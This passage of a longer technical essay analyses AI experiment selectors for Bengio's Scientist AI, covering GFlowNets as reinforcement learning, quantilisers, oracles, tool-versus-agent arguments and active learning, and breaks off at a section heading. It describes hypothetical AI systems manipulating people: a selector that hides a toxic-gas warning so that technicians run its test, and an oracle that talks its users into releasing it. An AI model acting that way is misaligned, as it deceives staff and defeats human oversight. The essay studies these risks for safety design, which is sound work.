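The score has no term for harm, so the selector doesn't use its 40 bits to cause harm or to avoid it. Suppose one recipe in a thousand gives off a toxic gas. If this is unrelated to how informative a recipe is, the chosen recipe has a 0.1% chance of giving off the gas, the same as one picked at random.

However, the features that make a test informative may also make it dangerous. A strong oxidiser might produce both a clearer colour and more gas. If a recipe's tendency to give off gas is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.3 with its score, the winner's probability of giving off gas rises to about 16%. With a correlation of −0.3, the winner almost never gives off gas. A selector that selected for gas would get it every time, so one that ignores gas is much safer, but even a weak correlation is enough to make a rare accident much more likely.

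Strong selection is harmless if every option on the list is acceptable, but dangerous if some options are harmful and especially useful for answering the question. If the options are all recipes made from twelve mild salts in a sealed tube, it doesn't matter for safety whether the choice took 4 bits or 40. But the most direct way to learn which mutations help a virus spread may be to make such viruses.

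The list also limits how elaborate the choice can be. Forty bits are equivalent to twelve decimal digits, which is enough to specify a broth but hardly enough to describe a scheme for deceiving the technician. A list of long written protocols could include such schemes, because those protocols are effectively plans.

### The 2025 experiment generator

Bengio and colleagues also start from the problem that no program can go through every possible experiment. They propose training two more neural networks on the predictor's output. The first estimates the information gain of an experiment from its description, and the second generates experiments.

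To make a training example for the estimator, a program takes a candidate experiment from an exploratory version of the current generator. It then uses the predictor to run one round of the usual simulation for expected information gain, with one theory and one result. The training target is that round's difference in log probability.

For the plate test, the program might draw the bacterial theory and simulate colonies, which have a probability of 0.9 under that theory and 0.5 overall. The target is then log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. If the program draws the same theory but simulates a clear plate, the target is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. The estimator's inputs don't include the theory or the result, so the output that minimizes its expected squared error is the average target. The acid theory gives the same two targets with the same probabilities, so the average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32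 = 0.53 bits, which is the expected information gain. Once trained, the estimator can score an experiment without simulating many theories and results.

The generator is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a model that builds an object piece by piece and samples finished objects in proportion to a reward. Suppose a broth has only two reagents, each at a low or high concentration, and the rewards are 0.1 for low-low, 0.2 for low-high, 0.3 for high-low and 0.4 for high-high. The flow through each choice of first reagent is the total reward of the recipes it leads to, which is 0.7 for high and 0.3 for low. The network therefore chooses high for the first reagent 70% of the time, then high for the second with probability 0.4/0.7. As a result, it makes high-high 40% of the time, in proportion to its reward.

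Training adjusts the network until the flows balance. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, describe a widely used loss, called trajectory balance:

loss = (log [Z × Π P_F / (R(x) × Π P_B)])²

Z is the network's estimate of the total flow, R(x) is the reward for the finished object x, and P_F is the probability of each step that built it. P_B is the probability of each step taken in reverse, which matters when several routes lead to the same object.

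Taking candidates from the current generator partly protects against the optimiser's curse. If the estimator overrates a recipe, the generator starts to produce it, and the recipe then enters the estimator's training data with new targets. This corrects the estimator only where it disagrees with the predictor, because the predictor supplies the theories, results and probabilities. If the predictor is wrong about a recipe, the new targets repeat the mistake.

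### A reinforcement learner that writes recipes

Bengio and colleagues offer this method as a way to do science without reinforcement-learning agents, but training a GFlowNet is itself a form of reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning would settle on high-high, the recipe with the highest reward. The entropy-regularised form also rewards the policy for being unpredictable. If a policy makes recipe x with probability p(x), and there is only one way to build each recipe, its objective is

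Σ p(x) × [log R(x) − log p(x)]

This is highest when p(x) is proportional to R(x), which is exactly how a GFlowNet samples.

Researchers knew this in 2021 but thought the match failed when an object could be built in several ways. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, illustrate the problem with three molecules, one of which can be assembled in two different orders. If all three have the same reward, the entropy-regularised policy makes the molecule with two orders half the time instead of a third. Now suppose the object is a broth whose reagents are optional and can be added in any order. Twelve reagents can be added in 479 million orders, so the policy would make a twelve-reagent recipe 479 million times as often as an equally informative recipe with one reagent.

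Tiapkin and colleagues showed that adding log P_B to the reward for each step removes the bias. With two equally likely routes, this halves each route's weight, and the molecule's share returns to a third. They proved that the best policy under the corrected reward is exactly the GFlowNet's, provided the entropy has a weight of 1 and later rewards count in full. The reinforcement-learning value of an unfinished object is the logarithm of the flow through it.

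The result also holds in practice. Tiapkin and colleagues used the reinforcement-learning algorithm M-DQN to generate molecules that bind to a protein, a task with about 10¹⁶ states. It found more distinct good molecules than three established GFlowNet methods, and its sampling matched the rewards better than two of them did. A year before the Scientist AI proposal, Deleu and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, published an extension of the proof. They wrote that GFlowNets and this kind of reinforcement learning are "in fact one and the same, up to a correction of the reward function".

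A defender can reply that sampling in proportion to reward is a different aim from maximising it. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) likewise notes that these equivalences concern a different objective from that of standard reinforcement learning. The generator's environment is also very small. Its state is an unfinished recipe, its actions add reagents, and its reward comes from the estimator. No reward depends on what happens in the laboratory, so training cannot directly strengthen behaviour that influences the staff or equipment.

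That defence is good, but it depends on where the training happens and what the reward measures, so it would be just as good if developers openly called the method reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the Scientist AI from agents trained in simulation partly by its lack of an explicit reward signal. This is true of the predictor but not of the generator, since they describe its predicted gain as "the reward for choosing an experiment". Training can therefore lead the generator, like any reinforcement learner, to exploit errors in its reward. The generator also learns to look ahead within a recipe, choosing the first reagent based on what the other eleven could add, even if the selector counts the whole recipe as one step.

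### Maximising, sampling and quantilising

Bengio and colleagues say that the probability of choosing an experiment should rise with its information gain, but they don't say how steeply. Deleu and colleagues control the steepness with a temperature parameter, and at low temperatures the sampler approaches a maximiser. In the molecule task, Tiapkin and colleagues raised the reward to powers between 4 and 16 to make good molecules appear more often.

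Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different compromise, the quantiliser. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she designed it for scores that leave out things people care about, as when a program is told to make money on the stock market but not to avoid causing a crash.

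The table applies these rules to the 10¹² recipes, which are all equally likely in the base distribution. Selection is the divergence from a random choice. The gas column uses the correlation of 0.3. Only the last column includes the software fault that gives one recipe in a billion a score of 1 bit.

| Rule | Selection (bits) | Predicted gain | Real gain | Gives off gas | Picks a faulty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
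| Random choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.1% | 1 in a billion |
| Sampling in proportion to gain | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14% | 5 in a billion |
| Sampling in proportion to gain¹⁶ | 6.5 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 1.3% | 5% |
| Best of 1,000 draws | 8.5 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 1.4% | 1 in a million |
| Quantiliser, top 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.5% | 1 in a million |
| Highest score | 39.9 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 16% | Certain |

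Sampling in proportion to gain is the gentlest rule, but it does hardly better than choosing at random, so a laboratory would be tempted to sharpen it by sampling in proportion to a power of the gain. With the 16th power, the sampler does nearly as well as the quantiliser but is about 50,000 times as likely to pick a faulty recipe. This is because the sampler gives more weight to a higher score, however absurd, while the quantiliser gives equal weight to everything in its top fraction.

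Better estimates make full maximisation less misleading and more attractive, because the milder rules then give up more gain. If only a tenth of the variance were error, the highest-scoring recipe would actually gain 0.71 bits, well above the plate, while the quantiliser's choice would gain 0.44.

MIRI reports Taylor's proof that a quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and that no other rule with the same guarantee does better on the score. Similarly, best-of-n can raise a recipe's probability by at most a factor of n, because the selector can choose only from the n draws.

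The strength of such a guarantee depends on the base distribution. With q at 0.1%, the limit on the probability of gas is 1,000 times the base rate of 0.1%, or 100%, which guarantees nothing. If the staff instead drew from recipes that experienced chemists might write, and only one in 100,000 of those gave off gas, the limit would be 1%.

The research cycle weakens the guarantee further, because the selector chooses again after every result. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games. Each choice can multiply a recipe's probability by 1,000, so an accident that required two particular recipes in a row could become up to a million times as likely as under the base distribution.

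## Who sets the question and who runs the experiment

Somebody has to decide what to learn from the winning recipe before a selector can rank 10¹² recipes, and somebody has to mix that recipe afterwards. In most proposals people do both jobs. Having people do each job guards against a different danger, and a laboratory can automate one while people still do the other.

### Information about one thing or about everything

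Let ψ be the quantity the staff have named, such as what killed a culture, and let θ be everything the predictor is unsure about, including ψ. The expected information gain about θ then has two parts:

EIG_θ(e) = EIG_ψ(e) + EIG_rest(e)

The last term is what someone who already knew ψ would still learn from the experiment. A selector that maximises the left-hand side chooses experiments for general information, while one that maximises EIG_ψ chooses them for targeted information about ψ.

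Suppose sequencing the dust on the laboratory floor would reveal which of 64 equally likely mixtures of microbes lives there, and the dust has nothing to do with the dead culture. Sequencing it would yield 6 bits of general information and no targeted information. The plate would yield 0.53 bits about the cause and little else, so a selector that maximizes general information would choose to sequence the dust.

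The gap between the two scores can grow without limit. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who cares about an unknown curve only between 0 and 1. Neighbouring points on the curve have similar heights, but distant points are almost independent. Ten noisy measurements at 10, 20, up to 100 provide 5 bits about the curve and practically nothing about the stretch from 0 to 1. As the number of measurements and the spacing grow together, the general gain goes to infinity and the targeted gain goes to zero. Bickford Smith and colleagues also let a program choose training examples for general information. Its predictions became less accurate as the pool grew, because a bigger pool contained more obscure examples to pick.

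This matters for the Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues call an experiment informative if it is likely to reduce uncertainty over the theories that explain the data. An experiment could therefore count as informative by reducing uncertainty about any of these theories, unless somebody restricts them to theories about the dead cultures. Bengio and colleagues do expect systems specialised in one domain to be enough for most research. That would narrow the theories to one field, but not to one question.

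Changing the question changes which parts of the world the experiments examine. If the staff ask which of four equally suspect technicians carried the bacteria in, another plate from the flask would provide no information, while swabbing everyone's hands could provide up to 2 bits. If they ask whether the strain can infect people, the most informative test may involve an animal. But the question doesn't restrict what the selector can examine to answer it. A technician's medical record might bear on whether bacteria killed the culture, and the selector would score it like any other evidence, so only the list of permitted experiments prevents the selector from choosing to check it.

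### A goal from outside is still a goal

Many agents receive their goals from people. A goal-conditioned agent has a policy π(a | s, g) that takes both the state s and a goal g as inputs, so a user can change the goal from one task to the next. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem are goal-conditioned. The selector also fits this description, with the staff's question as g. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (Huang, Acerbi and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that takes past results and information about the task as inputs and proposes the next experiment.

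A goal isn't safe just because a person supplied it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) discusses a well-known example in which people tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments.

Defenders can reply that when the question comes from outside, the system has no aim that it chose for itself or that outlasts the job. Drexler links subgoals such as self-preservation and gathering resources to final goals with no definite limit in scope or time. He proposes to organise advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. Separate systems, rather than one agent told to cure cancer, would model cells, design experiments and compare proposals, while people oversaw investment, experiments on living subjects and treatment.

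The question "What killed flask 12?" suits this model because the selector's work ends once the staff have the answer. "How do cells die?" doesn't, because a selector working on it would keep the same aim for years, even though a person chose it. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to start every query with no memory of earlier ones. They say that feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query could turn it into an agent. The research cycle has to feed the observations back somehow, so the aim can persist in the scaffold's records even if the predictor retains nothing between queries.

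The objection is therefore right that the selector can still be an agent when someone else sets its question. The reply is about risk, and it is convincing for narrow questions that come to an end.

### Questions the system asks itself

Things get harder when a system divides its question into parts. In the problem of the two covered coins, "What does the left coin show?" is a sensible sub-question, but a one-step selector never generates it. A designer could fix this by having the program write its own sub-questions and scoring each one separately. Looking at each coin would then gain 1 bit, and after both looks the program could answer the original question.

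But the program has now chosen two aims for itself, and the score doesn't tie them to the staff's question. "Who minted the coins?" could score just as well. If the program scores everything against the original question, a sub-question adds to the score only by contributing to the final answer, and it adds nothing once the staff have that answer. The program must then plan more than one step ahead to find that looking at the left coin is worthwhile. A designer who wants neither self-chosen aims nor longer-range planning has to ask people to approve the sub-questions.

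A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden mixes these arrangements, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. The researchers set the boundaries of the research. Within them, the system used about 60,000 known relationships in yeast biology to produce 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. The researchers picked hypotheses about five of the amino acids to test, and the system helped design the experiments and used the results to refine its later questions.

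### When the staff supply a decision

The staff may care less about what killed the culture than about what to do with the surviving flasks. They can then give the selector a list of possible actions a and a utility u(a, h) for taking each action when the true cause is h. The natural score is the value of information, which the decision theorist Ronald Howard set out in 1966:

VOI(e) = Σ p(y | e) × max_a E[u(a, h) | y, e] − max_a E[u(a, h)]

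This is how much better the best decision is expected to be with the experiment than without it. Huang and colleagues use a closely related quantity, which they define over predicted outcomes instead of hidden causes.

Suppose the staff must either add an antibiotic to the surviving flasks or move the cells to a less acidic medium, and they will lose flasks if they choose wrong. Besides the plate, they have a stain that always reacts if bacteria are the cause but also reacts 60% of the time if acid is. The plate gives 0.53 bits of information about the cause, and the stain gives 0.24. The table shows the value of each test in flasks saved.

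| Lost if they miss bacteria | Lost if they miss acid | Value of the plate | Value of the stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the more informative test has no value because its result can't change the decision. Even a clear plate leaves a 10% chance of bacteria, and with 100 flasks at stake the staff would still add the antibiotic. The stain can change the decision because it can rule out bacteria completely. In the third row, neither test can change the decision, so the selector orders neither, and the laboratory would change the medium without ever learning that bacteria were killing its cells.

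So the utilities determine which facts the laboratory finds out, although the selector still cannot favour an answer. As long as the utility depends only on the treatment and the cause, the selector can raise its score only by informing the decision. If the utility also includes the experiment's own effect on the flasks, the selector has a pragmatic objective in the full sense, and an "experiment" that adds antibiotic to every flask may score highest because it saves them.

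In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) choose experiments by the expected loss from the later decision, in tasks such as managing an epidemic and setting a drug dose. They prove that, when the decision depends on only some linear combinations of the unknown quantities, learning about the others adds nothing to the signal that improves the design. They also find that far more designs are close to optimal for the decision than information gain would suggest. This could help with safety, since staff could pick the least hazardous of many nearly equal designs.

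### Advice that has to be accepted

The value of information assumes that the staff will make the best decision once they have the result. Expected information gain similarly assumes that somebody will carry out experiment e, because p(y | e) is the probability of a result if they do. Both assumptions look like idealisations, but they remove a reason to manipulate people.

Drexler explains that an adviser optimised for results has to get its advice accepted, so it gains by distorting the costs and risks. If it is instead optimised for the results its advice would have if the client followed it, it gains nothing from persuasion, because the value of those results doesn't depend on how likely the client was to follow the advice.

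Suppose a new test gains 0.60 bits but may give off a toxic gas. Technicians run it half the time if the order mentions the gas and 90% of the time if it doesn't. They always run the plate, which gains 0.53 bits. A selector that scores orders gives the new test 0.30 bits with the warning and 0.54 without it, so it sends the order without the warning. A selector that scores completed tests gives the new test 0.60 bits with either wording, so its scores favor neither hiding the gas nor mentioning it. Developers can easily confuse scoring orders with scoring completed tests, for example by training a generator on which of its proposals the technicians accepted.

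Even without that mistake, a system that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call such a system an oracle and deliberately assume the worst case, in which it is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest reward for escaping its confinement, and has at least one possible answer that would lead its users to release it. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle gives that answer, however secure its confinement is. The laboratory's selector has no reward for escape, but the paper's two remedies show what a human link can and cannot do.

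A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only on rare occasions when a mechanism hides its answer from everyone and later compares it with what happened. In one test, a network predicts the profits of fictional companies. One company makes 6 if nobody sees the prediction. If the prediction is public, the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the predicted figure. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because publishing that figure makes it come true. The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and the company then makes 7.8 if that prediction is published. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a later paper, moves the hidden answers into the imagined world in which the system plans (section on oracles).

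This remedy works for the predictor, which can forecast the result of a plate that the staff will run anyway, but not for the selector, because an order that nobody reads leads to an experiment only if a machine carries it out.

The low-bandwidth oracle is closer to a selector. It can only pick from a short list of answers that people have good reason to think safe. A choice among 32 tests conveys 5 bits, compared with 40 for the broth recipe. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that answers which are harmless one at a time may be dangerous together, so the oracle's reward for each answer must be settled before it gives the next. The one-step selector meets this condition because its score is complete before the technician starts work, but a selector scored on a whole campaign does not. Armstrong and O'Rourke also recommend questions that break into small parts which people can verify separately.

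A technician can thus stop an order that looks wrong, but not a danger that nobody recognises or one spread over several orders that each look harmless. Long protocols make such dangers harder to catch. Bengio and colleagues concede that asking their system for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even without a formal reward.

### How closely people check

Drexler distinguishes three kinds of human involvement. Participation is work inside the process, such as running the plate. Guidance is setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring is watching for trouble so that people can step in. He thinks basic AI research could move quickly without participation, but expects many applications that act directly on the world to need extensive human involvement. He also warns that oversight isn't enough, because a system that gives people what they think they want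 can still harm them.

Reports from 2026 describe AI systems and people sharing the work. In R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*, the laboratory software vendor Benchling describes a "gated loop" in which its AI designs the method and drafts a notebook entry, then pauses while a person does the bench work. Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposed treatments for an eye disease and designed experiments. Researchers ran the experiments and gave Robin the results. Dnews' *Γιατί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη δεν μπορεί να κάνει καλή επιστήμη*, a Greek article on Robin and Google's Co-Scientist, adds that people set the original questions, assessed the hypotheses and checked the results.

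None of this shows how critically anyone read the protocols. A technician who follows a drafted notebook entry takes part in the experiment but may not review it. Better evidence would be the share of proposed experiments that people reject or change, and how often they catch a hazard planted as a test.

The clearest rule about review concerns documents. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, a life-science industry group, says a person looks at everything a model writes before it goes to a regulator, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. In the group's survey of 300 industry leaders, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and 1% in the wet lab. Companies have therefore had much more practice reviewing AI-written reports than AI-designed experiments.

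Automated laboratories move the review earlier. PoLARIS, a platform from North Carolina State University and Brown University, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. Scientists chose the starting materials and the property to improve, and the platform varied the proportions, temperature and reaction time. One experiment every six minutes leaves little time to consider each recipe, but people can examine the ingredients and the permitted temperature range before the first run.

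## Why predictors are pushed towards choosing their own data

The laboratory could drop the selector, let its staff choose every experiment and use the predictor only for forecasts. Critics doubt that anyone would do this for long, because a system that chooses its own data can learn faster than one that uses whatever data it is given. Their argument comes from an older debate about whether advanced AI systems would be tools or agents.

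### The case for tools

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky argued that tools are safer than agents. Karnofsky, then a director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising the organisation now called MIRI. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating, from a data set, which action would maximise some parameter. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows people the result, as Google Maps shows a route. By this definition, the selector is a tool if it prints "run a plate" and an agent if it sends that order to a robot.

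Some people had objected that a tool may need to collect data before it can score its options, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data set as fixed. If more data would help, people can use the tool to find out what to collect and why. He also said people could gradually stop reviewing some kinds of request once experience showed those requests were sound. His tool therefore includes a selector, and he expected people to review its requests less over time.

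According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, Yudkowsky replied that a tool AI is hard to build and isn't obviously the form that general AI should or will take. Showing people a plan is harder than it sounds. For example, if a program recommends a protein as a cancer drug, its users may have no way to check that the protein folds as predicted. Plenty of software also acts without first showing anyone a suggestion, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mixture.

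Karnofsky later came to agree more with his critics. He had thought the difference between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about AI, but he no longer believed this by the time he wrote *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). In a longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, though he still saw some potential in tools.

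### Gwern's argument

The essayist Gwern makes the fullest case against tool AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay's first argument is economic. People want a task done rather than advice on how to do it, and having a person approve each step slows the work. If a human takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of those decisions.

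The next premise is that an agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always choose not to act. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool. Gwern argues that the agent will usually be better, even at pure prediction, because the methods used to choose actions can also be used to choose how to learn. The table lists the kinds of choice he describes, with a laboratory example of each.

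| What the system chooses | Gwern's examples | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Which parts of an input to examine, and for how long | Spending longer on an unclear photograph of a plate |
| Training | Which stored examples to learn from, and how much to adjust | Training more often on rare infections |
| Data | Which examples somebody should label, which experiment to run | Ordering a plate |
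| Design | The network's settings and architecture | Adding a layer to the predictor |
| Environment | Exploration and adaptive trials | Infecting healthy cultures to see what happens |

Gwern concludes that agents will beat tools at both acting and thinking, so people who rely on tools will lose to people who use agents.

The premise that an agent can always refrain from acting is sound if, as Gwern acknowledges, the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. But this doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is, which could be zero. The premise also applies equally to any added freedom. A predictor with a one-step selector can do everything the predictor alone can, so the premise is as much a reason to prefer that simpler system to a bare predictor as it is to prefer a full agent. Gwern also notes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train,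 and that they may use data either more or less efficiently.

The table also uses the word "agent" more broadly than usual. An image classifier that decides how long to examine a photograph is making a choice, but it changes nothing outside the computer. Only the choices of data and environment affect what happens in the laboratory. If the classifier's choice counted as agency, many ordinary predictors would be agents, and the conclusion would be much less alarming.

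### Twenty labels against a million

Mathematics supports the premise about data. Suppose the laboratory has a million samples of growth medium, sorted by acidity. Cells live in every sample below a certain acidity and die in every sample above it, and the staff want to find that threshold. Each test labels one sample "live" or "dead".

A program that chooses the samples can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeat. It needs 20 tests for a million samples, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and about log₂ n tests for n samples. Staff who test samples at random find the exact threshold only once they have tested the two samples on either side of it, which takes about 667,000 tests on average and nearly a million in the worst case.

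The gap is smaller if a rough answer is enough. For thresholds without noise, random testing needs on the order of 1/ε labels to mislabel at most a fraction ε of the samples, while chosen tests need on the order of log(1/ε) (Zhu, 2023, *Interactive Machine Learning*). For an error of 1%, that is roughly 100 tests against 7. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that any method that finds a threshold from Λ labels without choosing its data has a version that chooses its data and needs at most log₂ Λ + 2 labels.

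This search is the one-step selector from the research cycle. Nearly all its advantage over random testing comes from the later tests. When all thresholds are equally likely, the middle sample has a 50% chance of being live, so testing it gains 1 bit, the most that any two-way result can give. A random first test gains 0.72 bits on average. Once only 10,000 samples remain in doubt, testing the middle one still gains a full bit, but a random test falls among them only 1% of the time and gains 0.007 bits on average.

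### When choosing gains little

Errors in the tests weaken this result. If each test is right 90% of the time, all twenty are right only 12% of the time, and a single error can discard the half that contains the threshold. Testing each chosen sample nine times and accepting the majority result raises the chance of success to 98%. This requires 180 tests, still far fewer than a million. The 98% figure assumes that errors are independent and no more frequent near the threshold.

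Real cells close to the threshold may live or die almost at random. Finding the threshold is then like deciding whether a nearly fair coin favours heads, and choosing which cells to test doesn't make their outcomes less random. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses this comparison to prove that a program may need on the order of 1/ε² labels to find a nearly optimal threshold rule, even if it chooses which examples to label.

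*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) gives a similar worst-case bound. If the best available rule has an error rate η, a learner that chooses its data needs at least on the order of dη²/ε² labels to get within ε of that rate, where d measures how rich the set of possible rules is. The bound for random data is dη/ε². When η is 10%, the two bounds differ by a factor of ten, far less than the gap between 20 and a million.

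How much a learner gains by choosing its data also depends on the problem. According to the survey *Active Learning* (2020), with two or more dimensions, such a learner may still need about 1/ε labels to reach error ε in the worst case, even without noise. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) explains that a learner can avoid this limit if it is allowed to ask more informative questions than "What is this sample's label?"

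Rare results make the search slow even when the samples lie on a line. Suppose cells survive only in a narrow band containing 1,000 of the million samples. Until a test hits the band, every result is "dead" and binary search can't start. Finding the first live sample takes about 1,000 random tests, and a program that knows nothing about the band can't do much better. Finding both edges then takes only about 40 more. A technician who remembers one flask that survived can save nearly all of these tests. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) shows that, for intervals like this one, counterexamples from a helper can be exponentially more useful than labels for samples the learner picks.

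Other results favour Gwern. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) recounts a 2010 proof that choosing data always needs fewer labels asymptotically, although a laboratory with a small budget may never collect enough labels to see the advantage. Zhu shows that exponential savings are possible without assuming low noise if the program may decline to classify uncertain cases, for a controlled penalty. A predictor that reports probabilities is well suited to identifying those cases.

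### Measured gains

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews laboratories in which a program selects experiments and machines run them. It compares how many experiments each method needed to reach the same result. At the median, the reference method needed six times as many experiments as the program, and this ratio tended to rise with the number of variables. In one simulation based on real measurements of palladium films, a program matched 10,000 random samples in 100 steps.

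These figures probably overstate what a laboratory would lose by letting people choose the experiments. The most common benchmark was random choice, which few scientists would use. Only about 40% of the 111 studies that Adesiji and colleagues examined reported a benchmark, and some of the others may have left out disappointing comparisons. The usual task was also the pragmatic one of finding the best material, so the sixfold gain doesn't measure how much faster the programs learned the answer to a question.

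The gains are much smaller where data are easy to get. In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) trained image classifiers on up to 30,000 labelled pictures. Choosing which pictures to label improved results by 1–4% over choosing at random. With randomly chosen pictures, training on altered copies and starting from a pretrained network improved results by up to 60%. Choosing the pictures as well improved results slightly further.

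*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports no significant difference in final accuracy between active and passive selection in any of 15 categories. For metal nuts, active selection reached the best accuracy in 4 rounds instead of 9. With either method, people reviewed enough cases to use up the available errors, so the order of review affected only the speed.

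### What observation cannot settle

Some questions can't be settled by observation alone, however much data people collect. Suppose half the flasks in a laboratory contain bacteria, and 90% of those are acidic, compared with 10% of the rest. The bacteria may produce the acid, or acid may let the bacteria grow. Both theories can predict the same records, with 45% of flasks containing bacteria and acid, 45% containing neither, 5% containing only bacteria and 5% containing only acid. If the theories start out equally likely, a million more records will leave them at 50% each.

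A technician can test whether bacteria produce acid or the acid comes first by adding bacteria to twenty flasks picked at random. If bacteria produce acid, about 18 of the flasks should become acidic. If the acid comes first, adding bacteria doesn't change the acidity, and about 10 should be acidic. This intervention has an expected information gain of 0.93 bits, while further observation has none.

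Observation can sometimes do better than this. Records of which came first would help, since causes precede effects. If a supplier once shipped a contaminated batch, that would serve as an accidental experiment. Bengio expected his system to learn causal theories from such changes, both natural and human-made. The example therefore shows that somebody or something has to intervene, but the predictor doesn't have to choose the intervention.

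### The charge of falling behind

Critics on the forum LessWrong apply the argument to the Scientist AI. They say that actively seeking information is usually the best way to do science, so a system barred from doing so will always trail competitors that do. This criticism applies most strongly to LawZero's current design, which does not seek experiments.

One reply is that people can choose the experiments. In his 2023 post, Bengio allowed people to ask the system for suggested experiments and decide for themselves what to do, while the system itself would not have knowledge-seeking as an explicit goal. A label is equally informative whoever chose it, and any technician can find the middle of a sorted list. But no technician can search 10¹² broth recipes. If the staff ask the predictor which recipe they would learn most from testing, a selector has to score and compare the recipes. People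 stay in charge of running experiments, but they need a selector when the list is long.

Defenders can also argue that existing data are enough for many purposes. Language models acquired broad abilities largely by predicting text that people had already written. In a 2023 discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one commenter said both camps had been fairly wrong, because AI had become more general than supporters of tools expected but was still "extremely non-agentic". Another predicted that developers would build agents unless people coordinated to stop them. Much of what developers have done since fits that prediction. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes their efforts to make AI agentic to business sense and customer demand. Even if fixed data are enough to produce a capable predictor, developers can still turn it into an agent.

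Finally, being slower doesn't make a system less safe. Bengio treats competition as a political and legal problem that he would address with regulation and international agreements. Karnofsky likewise thought that people who launch agents to gain power should be countered with security measures. This separates the question of whether a design is safe from the question of whether it can compete, which the critics conflate. But a safe design doesn't protect anyone unless it is adopted, and Bengio doubted that the current world order was well suited to the coordination required.

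### From choosing data to pursuing outcomes

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the selection rule of a self-driving laboratory with a separate term for each thing the program values:

score(a) = E[U(y, a)] + η × I(ω; y) − λ × cost(a) − κ × risk(a)

U is the utility of result y from experiment a, I is the expected information about the unknown ω, and η, λ and κ are weights. The search for the threshold needs only the information term and a list of samples. It already has the structure of an agent that seeks information, but its actions do little except label samples, and it needs no model of money, staff or computers.

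The system becomes more like the agents Bengio worries about when it can choose interventions in a world it models, because it then has a reason to influence the equipment. Adding U also gives it a preference among results. Gwern's premise about data supports including interventions, because they can settle questions that observation can't. It also supports planning several tests ahead. But it gives no reason to add U, and it doesn't require the program to carry out its own orders. His economic premise supports those two changes.

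*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason a tool might end up acting as an agent. If people ask a tool for the best plan that uses their resources, the tool is one of those resources, so the plan may be to let it act. This argument applies much less to a question that doesn't ask for a plan, such as what killed the culture in a flask.

The argument therefore shows that some questions require experiments and that choosing them well can greatly reduce the number needed. It doesn't show that a useful predictor must become an agent. The remaining pressure to let a predictor choose its own experiments is economic, and it is stronger in laboratories where human review takes up a larger share of the time. If a plate takes 24 hours and a technician spends ten minutes reviewing the order, dropping the review saves less than 1% of the time. At PoLARIS, which ran an experiment every six minutes,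 a six-minute review before each one would halve the output.

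## How the proponents of non-agentic scientist AI reply

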